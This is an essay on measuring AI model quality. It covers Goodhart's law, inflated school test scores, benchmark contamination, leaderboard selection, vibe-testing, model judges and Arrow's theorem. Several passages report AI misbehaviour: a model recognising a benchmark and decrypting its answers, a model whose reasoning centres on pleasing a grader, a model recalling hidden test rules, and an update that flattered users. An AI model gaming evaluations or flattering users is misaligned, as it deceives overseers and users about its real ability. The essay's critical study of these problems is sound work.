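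In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated a similar law about monetary policy in 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity can be real but depends on the institutions that existed when researchers collected the data. In a popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. That claim is stronger than Goodhart's, because he wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse.

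When teaching to a test makes its scores misleading, the usual reason is that the test covers only part of the subject. Suppose third-grade mathematics consists of 100 skills, and the test covers the same 20 every year. Pupils who know 60 of the 100, including 12 of the 20, score 60%. If their teacher teaches them the eight tested skills they lack, they score 100% but know only 68 skills. Pupils at another school, who know 80 skills, including 16 of the 20, score 80%. The first group has learned something, but anyone who compares the schools by their scores will wrongly conclude that the first group knows more mathematics.

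### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor American school district that published its schools' test results. In 1987 the district replaced its old multiple-choice test with another of the same kind. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores below are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for that time of year and 0.1 is one month of schooling:

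| Year | Test | Median school's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, in its last official year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, which schools no longer prepared for | 3.83 |

Scores fell in 1987 partly because the new test compared pupils with a more recent and higher-scoring national sample. But pupils in 1990 took the same old test as pupils in 1986, scored against the same national sample, and the median school did about four months worse. Over the same years, scores on the new test rose. Changes in the pupils' backgrounds could not explain the overall decline, since the share of minority pupils in these schools hardly changed on average.

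The results for reading were less clear. The median score fell by eight months when the district changed tests, and by 1990 it had recovered by only one month. The median school then did about equally well on both tests, so there was little sign that preparation had inflated its scores on the new test.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the evidence for blaming high stakes is thin, and that Koretz and colleagues named neither the district they studied nor its tests. The title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average, because almost every American state claimed in the 1980s that its pupils were above average. The anonymity makes the study hard to check, but the researchers had to promise it because many districts thought taking part was too politically risky. One district withdrew weeks before the testing. An earlier study by some of the same researchers also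 found that the rise in state scores in the late 1980s was partly spurious, because the federal government's own test did not confirm it.

### New questions in the same style

Testing bodies defend their tests by keeping the questions secret and writing parallel forms, versions with different questions on the same content. One form may be harder than another, so they also equate the scores. If two similar groups of pupils average 60 on one form and 55 on the other, with the same spread, a 55 on the harder form counts as a 60 on the easier one.

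These precautions prevent pupils from memorising answers, but they may not prevent other kinds of inflation. Koretz and colleagues gave some pupils a parallel form of the new test a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the two tests differed by no more than the equivalent of a month of schooling. This suggests pupils tried hard on the parallel form even though it didn't count, and that they hadn't simply memorised the official questions.

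Other pupils took a test of the same content in a different format, with open-ended questions and questions that had several right answers. To allow for the harder format, the researchers had equated the two tests using pupils in two other districts. In mathematics, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test than on the district's test, and in reading 7 points lower. They had apparently learned to do mathematics in the official test's format, which a parallel form in that same format would not have shown.

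Computerised admissions tests such as the GRE and GMAT choose later questions according to how well the candidate did on earlier ones. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that the same method can estimate a language model's ability on a safety benchmark with 95% reliability from about 31 of its 4,985 items. A tester who shows each model so few items could keep most of them secret for longer. But a program that always picks the most informative items will keep showing the same ones, and those will leak first.

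### Models that have seen the answers

A company can contaminate its training data unintentionally, because the text it collects from the web includes copies of benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that blog posts and teaching materials discuss problems from the benchmarks, and that filters for exact copies miss paraphrases.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for contamination in four base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a programming problem from the benchmark HumanEval, then wrote out the next four problems with their official solutions, including the misspelling "examble". None of this was in its prompt. Over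 many runs, it recited 96% of HumanEval.

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item as wrong:

| Base model | Original score | Score with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE loses 16.6 points and falls from first place to last when the items it recited are counted as wrong. On HumanEval, its score drops from 100% to 3.7%, the share of problems it didn't recite. The lower score isn't an estimate of its ability, because it would probably have solved many of the recited items anyway. The 16.6-point loss is the most that those items could have added to its score. Items it had seen but didn't recite, or had seen only in paraphrase, could have added more.

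Recitation isn't always a sign of contamination either. WinoGrande, a language benchmark, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model shown one can often write the other. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of WinoGrande.

Testers can also detect contamination by changing the questions, or by comparing a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that studies of altered questions consistently found lower scores. Qin and colleagues ran two assistant models on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

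These drops of 13 and 16 points could mean that the models had learned habits that suited only the original tasks, or that the altered tasks are harder. Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out could help show which. If it did equally well on both versions, the alterations probably didn't make the tasks harder.

The evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro is more direct. One task in Terminal-Bench 4 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range. The instructions don't mention ranges, but when Qin and colleagues asked the model what its instructions were, it listed all four. A good musician could roughly guess the ranges. But guessing doesn't explain as easily an earlier finding that Qin and colleagues cite, in which researchers edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules and the model continued to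 follow the old rule.

Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

### Training towards a benchmark

A company can also raise a score without using any of the test items. It can write thousands of similar problems to train its model on, or train the model to give the kind of answer that an automatic grader rewards. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen gradually and in good faith. If researchers try many training methods over the years and keep the ones that raise a popular benchmark's scores, the methods they keep will suit that benchmark particularly well.

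The biology software company LatchBio suspected something like this in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model matched the leading models on coding benchmarks but did only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on most of LatchBio's biology benchmarks. This difference alone proves little, since a model can be better at coding than at biology. More suspiciously, the model's written reasoning often covered how to satisfy a "grader", even when there wasn't one.

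Fresh questions in the same style would not reveal this kind of training, for the same reason that the parallel form revealed no problem in Koretz's district. Testers would need to test the same skill with questions in a different style.

### Choosing which score to publish

Arena's users write new prompts every day, so a company can't train its model on the exact prompts voters will use. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the rating by about 100 points.

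Part of such a gain can be real. If ten versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the best rating would be only about 8 points too high. A 100-point gain would require the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Unless ratings are extremely noisy, most of that variation would reflect what voters prefer, so the company would have found a version they like better. The comparison is still unfair to a rival that gets only one try. Singh and colleagues also point out that Arena did not guarantee the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

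Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Large companies have more of this data because Arena shows their models to voters more often. The team concludes that companies are overfitting to Arena, meaning their models improve on its prompts rather than in general. The win rates alone don't show that, because people may ask for similar things outside Arena. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say Cohere's submissions led them to investigate.

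Companies have even more freedom when they run the tests themselves. A company that tries several settings and reports the best score can gain points without changing its model. Companies said very little about the harnesses, prompts and settings behind the scores they had published by September 2026. Marie (2026) observes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that anyone who went by those scores might have concluded that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

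### Keeping and replacing the questions

Benchmark makers have adopted some of the testing bodies' defences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they commonly publish a sample of the items, keep the rest private and replace items over time. But a private set is harder to check. Outsiders found many of the faulty items in older benchmarks because they could read them. Private items are also not fully secret, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company's computers.

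When benchmark makers replace items, they have to put scores from the old and new sets on the same scale, or a change in difficulty will look like a change in ability. This should be easier with models than with people, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change between tests, while a pupil tested a year later has learned something. The copy should come from before either set was public, because a model that had memorised the old items would make the new ones look harder than they are.

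### Will every good measure be spoiled?

An inflated score overstates the skill behind it. Koretz and colleagues could detect inflation only because they had other tests that the schools hadn't prepared for. Inflation is therefore no evidence that mathematical skill, or a model's skill at coding, is unmeasurable, since detecting inflation requires a better measure of the same skill.

Someone might still argue that no good measure can last:

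1. People use a good measure to make decisions that matter to whoever is measured.
2. Whoever is measured then has a reason to raise the score.
3. It is always easier to raise the score by some trick than by improving the quality behind it.
4. So people will use the trick, and the measure will stop being good.

Premise 3 is true of many tests but not all. A sprinter can't get a better time over 100 metres without covering the distance faster. In the example of the 100 skills, the trick works because the test covers the same 20 every year. If the testers drew 20 skills at random each year, teaching any eight new skills would raise the expected score by eight points, which is how much more of the subject the pupils would know. Teachers might still choose the eight easiest to teach, and they could train pupils in the test's format unless that varied too.

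This defence requires a list of everything the test might cover. Nobody has such a list for coding or for helping people with their work, so developers will probably find some tricks that work on any fixed benchmark. But developers don't all use these tricks to the same degree. Two of the four base models lost less than 2 points when Qin and colleagues marked the recited items wrong, although all four companies had reasons to want high scores on the same benchmarks. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the problem as overuse of a metric, which can help people improve a system until pushing it further becomes useless or harmful.

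Premise 1 also has exceptions, because a measure can matter to the people who use it but not to the people it measures. A hospital that tests how well models summarise its own discharge letters may base an expensive decision on the result, but no AI company will train a model to pass one hospital's private test. If thousands of hospitals ran such tests, companies would have a reason to train for what the tests have in common, and much of that would be skill at summarising discharge letters.

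## Qualities that judges recognise but cannot define

An experienced editor may see at once which of two obituaries is better written but struggle to explain why. Programmers describe taste in code similarly. Some people say they can sense how capable a language model is after using it for a while, and call this "big model smell". If such qualities are real but no scoring rule captures them, benchmarks will not measure them, however carefully people write the questions.

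The philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit, and argued in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Engineers still taught programs to recognise faces by training them on photographs, although nobody had written down how to do it.

Someone who says that good writing escapes every rubric, meaning every written list of marking criteria, could have any of three things in mind:

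- **Nobody can state the rule.** Editors respond to the same features of a text each time, but they don't know which features these are.
- **There is no rule.** A joke may lift one obituary and ruin another, so editors have to judge each text on its own.
- **Editors only think they perceive a quality.** They are really responding to the writer's name or their own mood, and would disagree if they judged unsigned texts separately.

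A program might learn an unstated rule from examples. If there is no rule, testers could still ask the editors for their judgements, as long as the editors agree with each other. But there is nothing to measure if the editors only imagine the quality they think they recognise.

### One essay, 142 marks

In 1912, the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same school English papers to 200 teachers. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports that 142 teachers marked one of these papers out of 100, giving it marks from 50 to 98. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that 22 teachers failed one of the papers, which the pupil's own teacher had passed.

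The teachers' disagreement does not show that they only imagined they could see quality. When Starch and Elliott repeated the study with a geometry paper, the marks varied even more, apparently in part because some teachers took off marks for untidy work and others ignored it. When British examiners re-marked national mathematics papers from 1977, the two sets of marks had correlations of 0.98 to 1.00. The early disagreement about geometry therefore came from the way teachers marked, and is not evidence that geometry lacks right answers. Agreement improved less in English. For papers from the late 1970s, the correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and the lowest tended to come from papers that relied on essays.

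Training doesn't reliably remove the differences between markers. Brimi, a schoolteacher, had 90 colleagues from one district mark the same essay after at least two days' training on a rubric with headings such as "ideas", "organization" and "voice". Among the 73 who marked out of 100, the marks ran from 50 to 96. This was a weak test of the rubric, though, because each teacher decided how many points each heading was worth. The essay also argued that abortion should be illegal, so the teachers' own opinions may have affected their marks.

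Some researchers believe that markers learn a shared standard by talking to one another, and that part of it can't be written down. In one American study, markers who worked together in a supervised group reached a reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for markers who worked at home from written instructions. But Baird, Greatorex and Bell compared British examiners who had discussed the marking scheme at a meeting with examiners who had only read it, and found that the meeting made no difference. Baird and colleagues point out that these examiners had already marked other papers for 2 to 15 years. The examiners may therefore have already known the unwritten part of the standard.

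Examiners also disagree with themselves. The Spectator (1936) described an investigation in which examiners marked the same papers twice. In 92 of 210 cases, the examiner gave a different verdict (fail, pass or credit) the second time. Differences in taste between examiners can't explain these changes.

### Using judges as an instrument

Adding several people's marks together makes marking more consistent than training the markers does. In a British trial from the 1960s, four teachers each marked biology essays by 290 pupils, giving every essay a single mark for overall impression. Any two teachers' marks correlated at 0.64 on average, which the researchers thought too low. The sum of two teachers' marks correlated at 0.84 with the sum of the other two teachers' marks.

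Suppose each mark consists of something that all the markers respond to, plus an error of the marker's own. If single markers correlate at r, the totals of two teams of n markers should correlate at:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.64, the formula gives 0.78 for teams of two and 0.88 for teams of four, so each extra marker helps less than the one before. With r = 0, it gives 0 for a team of any size, so pooling marks can't produce agreement between judges who perceive nothing in common. The biology teachers must therefore have been responding to something in the essays.

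Markers of a biology exam can agree with each other without rewarding good biology. Cox objected in 1967 that using several markers is merely a way to get the same mark every time. If all teachers favour neat handwriting, adding more teachers only measures handwriting more precisely. Stephen Wiseman, who had used teams of four to mark school entrance essays in the 1940s, thought that markers should disagree somewhat, because each notices different merits and their total mark then covers more of them. But he insisted that each marker be consistent.

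In another method, comparative judgement, assessors decide only which of two pieces is better. A strict marker and a lenient one can then give the same answer, and a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry turns many answers into a scale. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of such data and found that ten comparisons for each piece are generally enough. For 100 essays that means 500 comparisons, since each comparison involves two essays.

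American educators had a similar idea a century ago. *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing* proposed a series of sample texts that would rise in equal steps of merit. *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale* reports how 160 members of a conference on English teaching judged such samples, which ranged from high-school work to passages by Hawthorne and Thackeray. Their judgements gave each sample an amount of merit without anyone having to define merit first. Judges can therefore serve as a measuring instrument without a definition, at least in the sense that another team of judges would get similar results. But more agreement among judges can't show whether the scale measures good writing.

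### How people test models by feel

Many users try out a new model on their own tasks and form an opinion, which is known as vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical. It found that 82% said they had done this, and 86% said a model had at some point felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often judged answers by correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and how well the answer fitted their way of working (41%).

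Itzhak and colleagues also studied 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They found that testers vary both what they ask and how they judge the answer. They listed seven dimensions on which prompts vary, including how complex the task is, how much context the prompt gives and how much it leaves unsaid. They listed another eleven for how testers judge answers, including clarity, tone, mental effort for the reader, handling of ambiguity and trustworthiness.

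To see whether this list could be put to work, they invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and gave each one preferences. A language model rewrote 100 short programming problems from an existing benchmark to suit each user. Other language models then compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judges' verdicts on clarity, tone and so on decided. These are the win rates of GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company:

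| Invented user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The preferred model changed for the beginner and the intermediate learner but not for the other two. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 tended to give a brief solution, while the smaller model explained its answer like a tutor, which suited a beginner. Once the request was rewritten to reflect what the beginner wanted, GPT-5.1 usually won. In a comparison of two Qwen models, rewriting had much less effect.

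There is little evidence that real users would agree with the model judges. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the verdicts. They agreed with the model judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but the check was inconclusive on the rewritten ones. The changes in the last column may partly reflect biases in the judging models.

The study shows that people can name much of what they mean by a model's vibe. But a judge who rates "clarity" still has to recognise it without a definition, so naming these qualities replaces one undefined quality with several narrower ones. That is useful if judges agree more on the narrower ones.

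### What wins votes

In spring 2024, Arena voters liked Meta's Llama 3 70B about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although both beat it on standard benchmarks. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) examined whether its style could explain this. They had GPT-4o read pairs of answers and propose traits on which the models differed, such as formal versus friendly. Two cheaper models then judged which answer in each pair had more of each trait. The researchers dropped any trait on which these judges barely agreed and used the rest to predict the votes.

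Llama joked more, used more formatting such as bold type, and commented less on ethics, and voters tended to prefer answers with these traits. The ten main traits identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but predicted the voter's choice only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Style therefore explains some of Llama's success, but individual votes depended mostly on other factors.

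The traits that win votes depend on the task. For writing and conversation, voters favoured detailed answers, humour and expressed emotion. For science, mathematics and coding, answers with these traits tended to lose, and careful reasoning mattered most. Extra length can also hurt an answer. On mathematics problems that GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B had both solved, model judges preferred GPT-4o's answers 76% of the time, and over-explaining counted against an answer.

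Dunlap and colleagues warn that these are correlations. An accurate answer may seem more engaging because it is clear, in which case voters are rewarding accuracy. A direct test would show voters two copies of the same answer, one with added headings and bold type. If the formatted copy won 60% of the votes, formatting alone would be worth about 70 points on Arena. Someone who wants a pleasant companion might want those points counted, but they would mislead someone who reads the ranking as a measure of reasoning.

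Flattery is a more serious problem because the voter may like it and be worse off. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said that its tests had looked good and that users who tried the update early had seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The experts had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the tests or the users' preferences, but one case doesn't show how often such feelings are false alarms.

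### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use language models to grade answers. Dunlap and colleagues checked their method against an earlier study in which 200 people described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. The method found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts and took questions literally where people worked out a hidden meaning. Mowshowitz similarly criticised GPT-6.2 Astra for often failing to work out what the user wanted.

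*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) examined nine language models as judges of hate speech in comments written by people. Thousands of people had already rated the comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment insults a group or calls for violence. The study used an extended Rasch model, which estimates how hateful each comment is, how hateful a comment must be to score high on each question, and how strict each rater is.

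All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Testers can correct for this as they would for a harsh essay marker, by adding or subtracting a constant. Other biases are harder to correct:

- Every model was even quicker to see hatefulness when the comment was about Muslims, and most models were slower to see it when the comment was about gay people.
- When Sachdeva and Boudol put the ten questions in reverse order, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would move up to the next more hateful answer fell by almost half. The shift was clear only in the four least capable models.

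A judge of models' answers could be similarly biased towards one company's style, and no constant would correct that. Dunlap and colleagues note that model judges tend to favour their own answers.

Agreement among models also doesn't prove that they are using a scale properly. The models agreed well on the question about violence, but a higher answer on its five-point scale did not always require a more hateful comment. Two teachers' marks were better than one teacher's because their errors were partly independent, but language models learn from much the same text, so a second model may repeat the first one's errors.

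### Judging someone cleverer than oneself

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the programmer Goedecke doubts both benchmarks and first impressions. When GPT-5 came out, most people thought it was weak. Three months later, Goedecke preferred a version of it, GPT-5-Codex, to every other model for programming. The example is imperfect because that version was adapted for programming, and the early critics may have been judging something else. Goedecke is undecided whether people can sense a model's capability, but thinks they could very easily fool themselves.

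Goedecke also gives a reason why the sense should fail for the best models. We notice that someone is less clever than we are when they miss our points or contradict themselves. When someone cleverer confuses us, we can't easily tell insight from nonsense. If so, models would seem to improve quickly until they passed the person judging them, and then stop. Goedecke would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s, so all the stronger programs since then would feel much the same to play against.

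But a poor chess player can find out which of two programs is stronger by making them play each other. Judges don't need to follow the reasoning if they can see the result. A programmer can check next month whether the new code broke anything. Results are harder to check for an essay, or for advice whose effects take years to appear, so Goedecke's worry still applies to those.

In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter worries that people ignore whatever they can't easily measure. Reiter works on AI for patients and has repeatedly seen language models write things that upset patients. GPT-4.5 seemed more sensitive to emotion, but a journalist suggested to Reiter that abilities outside the standard benchmarks are seen as less important. Reiter calls this circular, because when few people care about benchmarks for emotional skill, the skill seems unimportant, and even fewer people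 want to build the benchmarks. Reiter had tried to get support for building one and failed.

### An experiment with letters to patients

Reiter's example suggests a way to test which account of such qualities is right. Suppose two models each write a letter for each of 300 patients, explaining the patient's test results. Doctors make sure that the letters are accurate. Staff then remove anything that identifies the model and give all the letters the same layout and roughly the same length. Five experienced nurses separately choose the kinder and clearer of the two letters for each patient. A month later, they repeat some of the choices with the letters in the opposite order.

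If the nurses respond to no shared quality in the letters, any two will agree on about 150 of the 300 pairs by chance. Suppose they agree on 225. If one letter in each pair really is better and the nurses make independent mistakes, each nurse is right about 85% of the time, and the majority of the five is right about 97% of the time. However, the nurses would agree just as often if they all preferred the same friendly opening.

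The hospital can check this by sending each patient one of the two letters, chosen at random, and asking afterwards what the patient understood and how upsetting the letter was. If 80% of those who got the nurses' choice understood their results, compared with 60% of the others, the difference would be almost four times its standard error. The nurses' judgement would then predict patients' understanding, which matters to patients. Paying for that judgement would be worthwhile only if it predicted understanding better than a count of long words does.

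To find out whether anyone can state the rule, the nurses could study 200 of the pairs and write a rubric. People with no nursing experience would have to apply it to the remaining 100, because a nurse who reads "be kind" in a rubric can fall back on the judgement that the rubric is supposed to replace. A program could also learn from the nurses' choices on the first 200 pairs and try to predict their choices on the other 100.

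| What the hospital finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nurses agree no more than chance | They only think they perceive a shared quality |
| Nurses agree, but patients do no better with their choice | They share a taste that doesn't help patients |
| Their choice helps patients, and outsiders can reproduce it with the rubric | The quality is definable |
| Their choice helps patients, the rubric fails, and the program succeeds | There is a rule that nobody has managed to state |
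| Their choice helps patients, and both the rubric and the program fail | There may be no rule, or 200 examples may be too few to learn it |

The last result could not prove that no rule exists, because a better program might find one later. The hospital could still use the nurses to choose between models. It would need to check their choices against patients' answers from time to time, particularly if a company began training its models to please nurses.

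"Big model smell" could be tested in a similar way. Experienced programmers would use two unlabelled models for a week each and record which seemed more capable. Over the next three months, other programmers would give both models the same real work and record how much of the output they could use. If the first group's impressions agreed with one another and predicted the later results better than benchmark scores did, the first group would have sensed something that the benchmarks did not measure.

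## Whether overall quality can be one number

Even if testers could measure every merit of a language model perfectly, they might still be unable to say which of two models is better, because the ranking can depend on how much each merit counts. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on writing, while model B scores 70 and 78. If the two skills count equally, A wins by 75 to 74. If coding counts for 40% and writing for 60%, B wins by 74.8 to 72. A comes out ahead whenever coding counts for more than about 47%, and no further test of either model would show how much coding should count.

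Even with equal weights, a task's effect on the overall ranking depends on how spread out its scores are. Suppose the coding score comes from multiple-choice questions with four options, and someone replaces half of the answer key with random answers. Every model now scores about 25% on those questions, so A's coding score falls to 57.5 and B's to 47.5. A's lead on coding has halved, and B now wins overall by 62.75 to 58.75. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, altered the tasks of a public leaderboard in this way and greatly changed the order of its top models. They looked for the alterations with the largest effect, so accidental ones would usually change the order less.

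### Three merits in a circle

One way to avoid weights is to count how many merits favour each model. Suppose we add a model C and rank all three on accuracy, speed and brevity:

| Merit | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B on accuracy and brevity, B beats model C on accuracy and speed, and C beats A on speed and brevity. Whichever model we choose, another is better on two of the three qualities. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of cycle in majority voting in 1785.

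*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found real examples in the scores of older models on MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. A search for such circles found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. But across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and merits, counting merits gave a consistent order 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was always consistent when the merits were three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time when they were one measure of accuracy plus speed and brevity.

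The formal logic example also shows that counting merits gives large and small differences equal weight. GPT-4 answered 65% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 only 40%. GPT-3.5's answers were shorter, averaging 1 byte (about one character) to GPT-4's 1.17, and it was faster by less than a tenth of a second. Hardly anyone would give up 25 points of accuracy for those savings.

### What Arrow proved

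The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no cleverer way of combining rankings avoids all such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the result for voters, but it also applies to merits. If there are at least three models and more than one merit, no rule for turning the separate rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

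- The rule works whatever order the models have on each merit.
- It always gives one consistent order, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If A is ahead of B on every merit, A is ahead of B overall.
- No single merit decides every comparison by itself.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on their order on each merit, and not on how any other model does.

Counting merits breaks the rule against circles. Many leaderboards instead average each model's places, which breaks the last condition. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history by their average place for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped a place for speed and GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 now ranked above Claude, although neither model had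 changed.

A benchmark can keep irrelevant changes from altering its overall ranking by using tasks that all rank the models alike, but then it measures little more than one quality. Zhang and Hardt examined 18 benchmarks and found that the more the tasks' rankings differed, the more an irrelevant change could alter the overall ranking.

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply when one person weighs several values. She reasoned that a voting rule has to handle any set of preferences because voters can change their minds, whereas a rule for weighing values doesn't, because a given set of options has only one order on each value. This is a fair reply for someone choosing once among three models. But leaderboard makers have to choose a rule before they know how next year's models will rank, and Zhang and Hardt state their version of the theorem for any list of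 models.

A better way around Arrow's theorem is to use scores instead of only rankings. Averaging scores meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores, because model A's average stays the same whichever other models take the test. Arrow excluded such methods because he saw no sense in adding one person's strength of preference to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that numbers avoid Arrow's result only if they are comparable. For models, this means knowing how many seconds of waiting are as bad as one extra error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen also argued that such comparisons can be justified when the aim is to evaluate options rather than hold a vote. Choosing a model is an evaluation, and a company may well know how long it would wait to avoid an error.

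Even rough grades can meet Arrow's conditions, once those are restated for grades. Testers could grade each model's accuracy, speed and brevity as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and rank the models by their middle grade. But they would still have to judge how much speed is worth in terms of accuracy, for example by deciding what speed deserves the same grade as 80% accuracy. Arrow's theorem therefore allows a single number, provided that someone makes such judgements.

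### Concepts with no common core

A single number for overall quality may be hard to make because "a good model" has no exact meaning. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) distinguishes precisely defined concepts, such as the mortality rate, from *Ballung* concepts, such as health, poverty and disability. The name comes from a German word for a crowded urban area with no clear edge. The things a *Ballung* concept covers resemble one another in overlapping ways, often with no feature common to all of them, and which features matter depends on the purpose. "A good language model" seems to be this kind of concept. A model that proves theorems, one that tutors children patiently and a small one that runs on a phone can all be good without having much in common.

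Bradburn and colleagues describe three ways to measure such a concept. Researchers can pick one precise feature and drop the rest, report a table of features, or combine the features into an index. A table keeps more of the meaning but often can't rank everything. For example, if several European countries have mixed results across signs of health, Bradburn and colleagues think there is no fact about which has the healthiest population.

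An index can rank everything, but it can also mislead badly. The Hamilton scale for depression gives up to 4 points for suicidal thoughts or acts, up to 6 for insomnia and up to 4 for fidgeting. A patient who has attempted suicide can get the same score on these questions as one who only fidgets and sleeps badly. A sedative could also improve the scores in a drug trial without relieving depression. In a large diabetes trial, strict control of blood sugar reduced a combined measure of bad outcomes by 12%. Most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for laser eye treatment, and the number of patients who lost vision did not change significantly.

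Bradburn and colleagues say that an index of a *Ballung* concept creates a new, more manageable concept instead of measuring the original one. The new concept can be very useful. For example, doctors score newborns on breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and add the five scores with equal weights. The total, called the Apgar score, has the narrow purpose of quickly checking how a baby is doing after birth.

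Temperature also began as a rough idea and became exact, so someone might hope that model quality will too. Bradburn and colleagues agree that a rough start doesn't make something a *Ballung* concept. The general factor in models' scores doesn't determine how much a novelist should care about mathematics when one model writes better and another calculates better, so it supports this hope less than it might seem to.

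### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Even one person with a clear purpose may find that neither of two models is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that when neither of two things is better, they needn't be equally good. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than the first. If the coffee and the first tea were equally good, the more fragrant tea would also have to taste better than the coffee, but it may well not. It is hard to reply that one drink was better and you failed to notice, because you are the authority on how they taste to you.

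Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. Many philosophers conclude that such pairs can't be compared, but Chang disagrees. Chang imagines a long series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each a little worse than the last in one respect, and ends with a very bad one. Mozart was clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two can be compared. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Chang says the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

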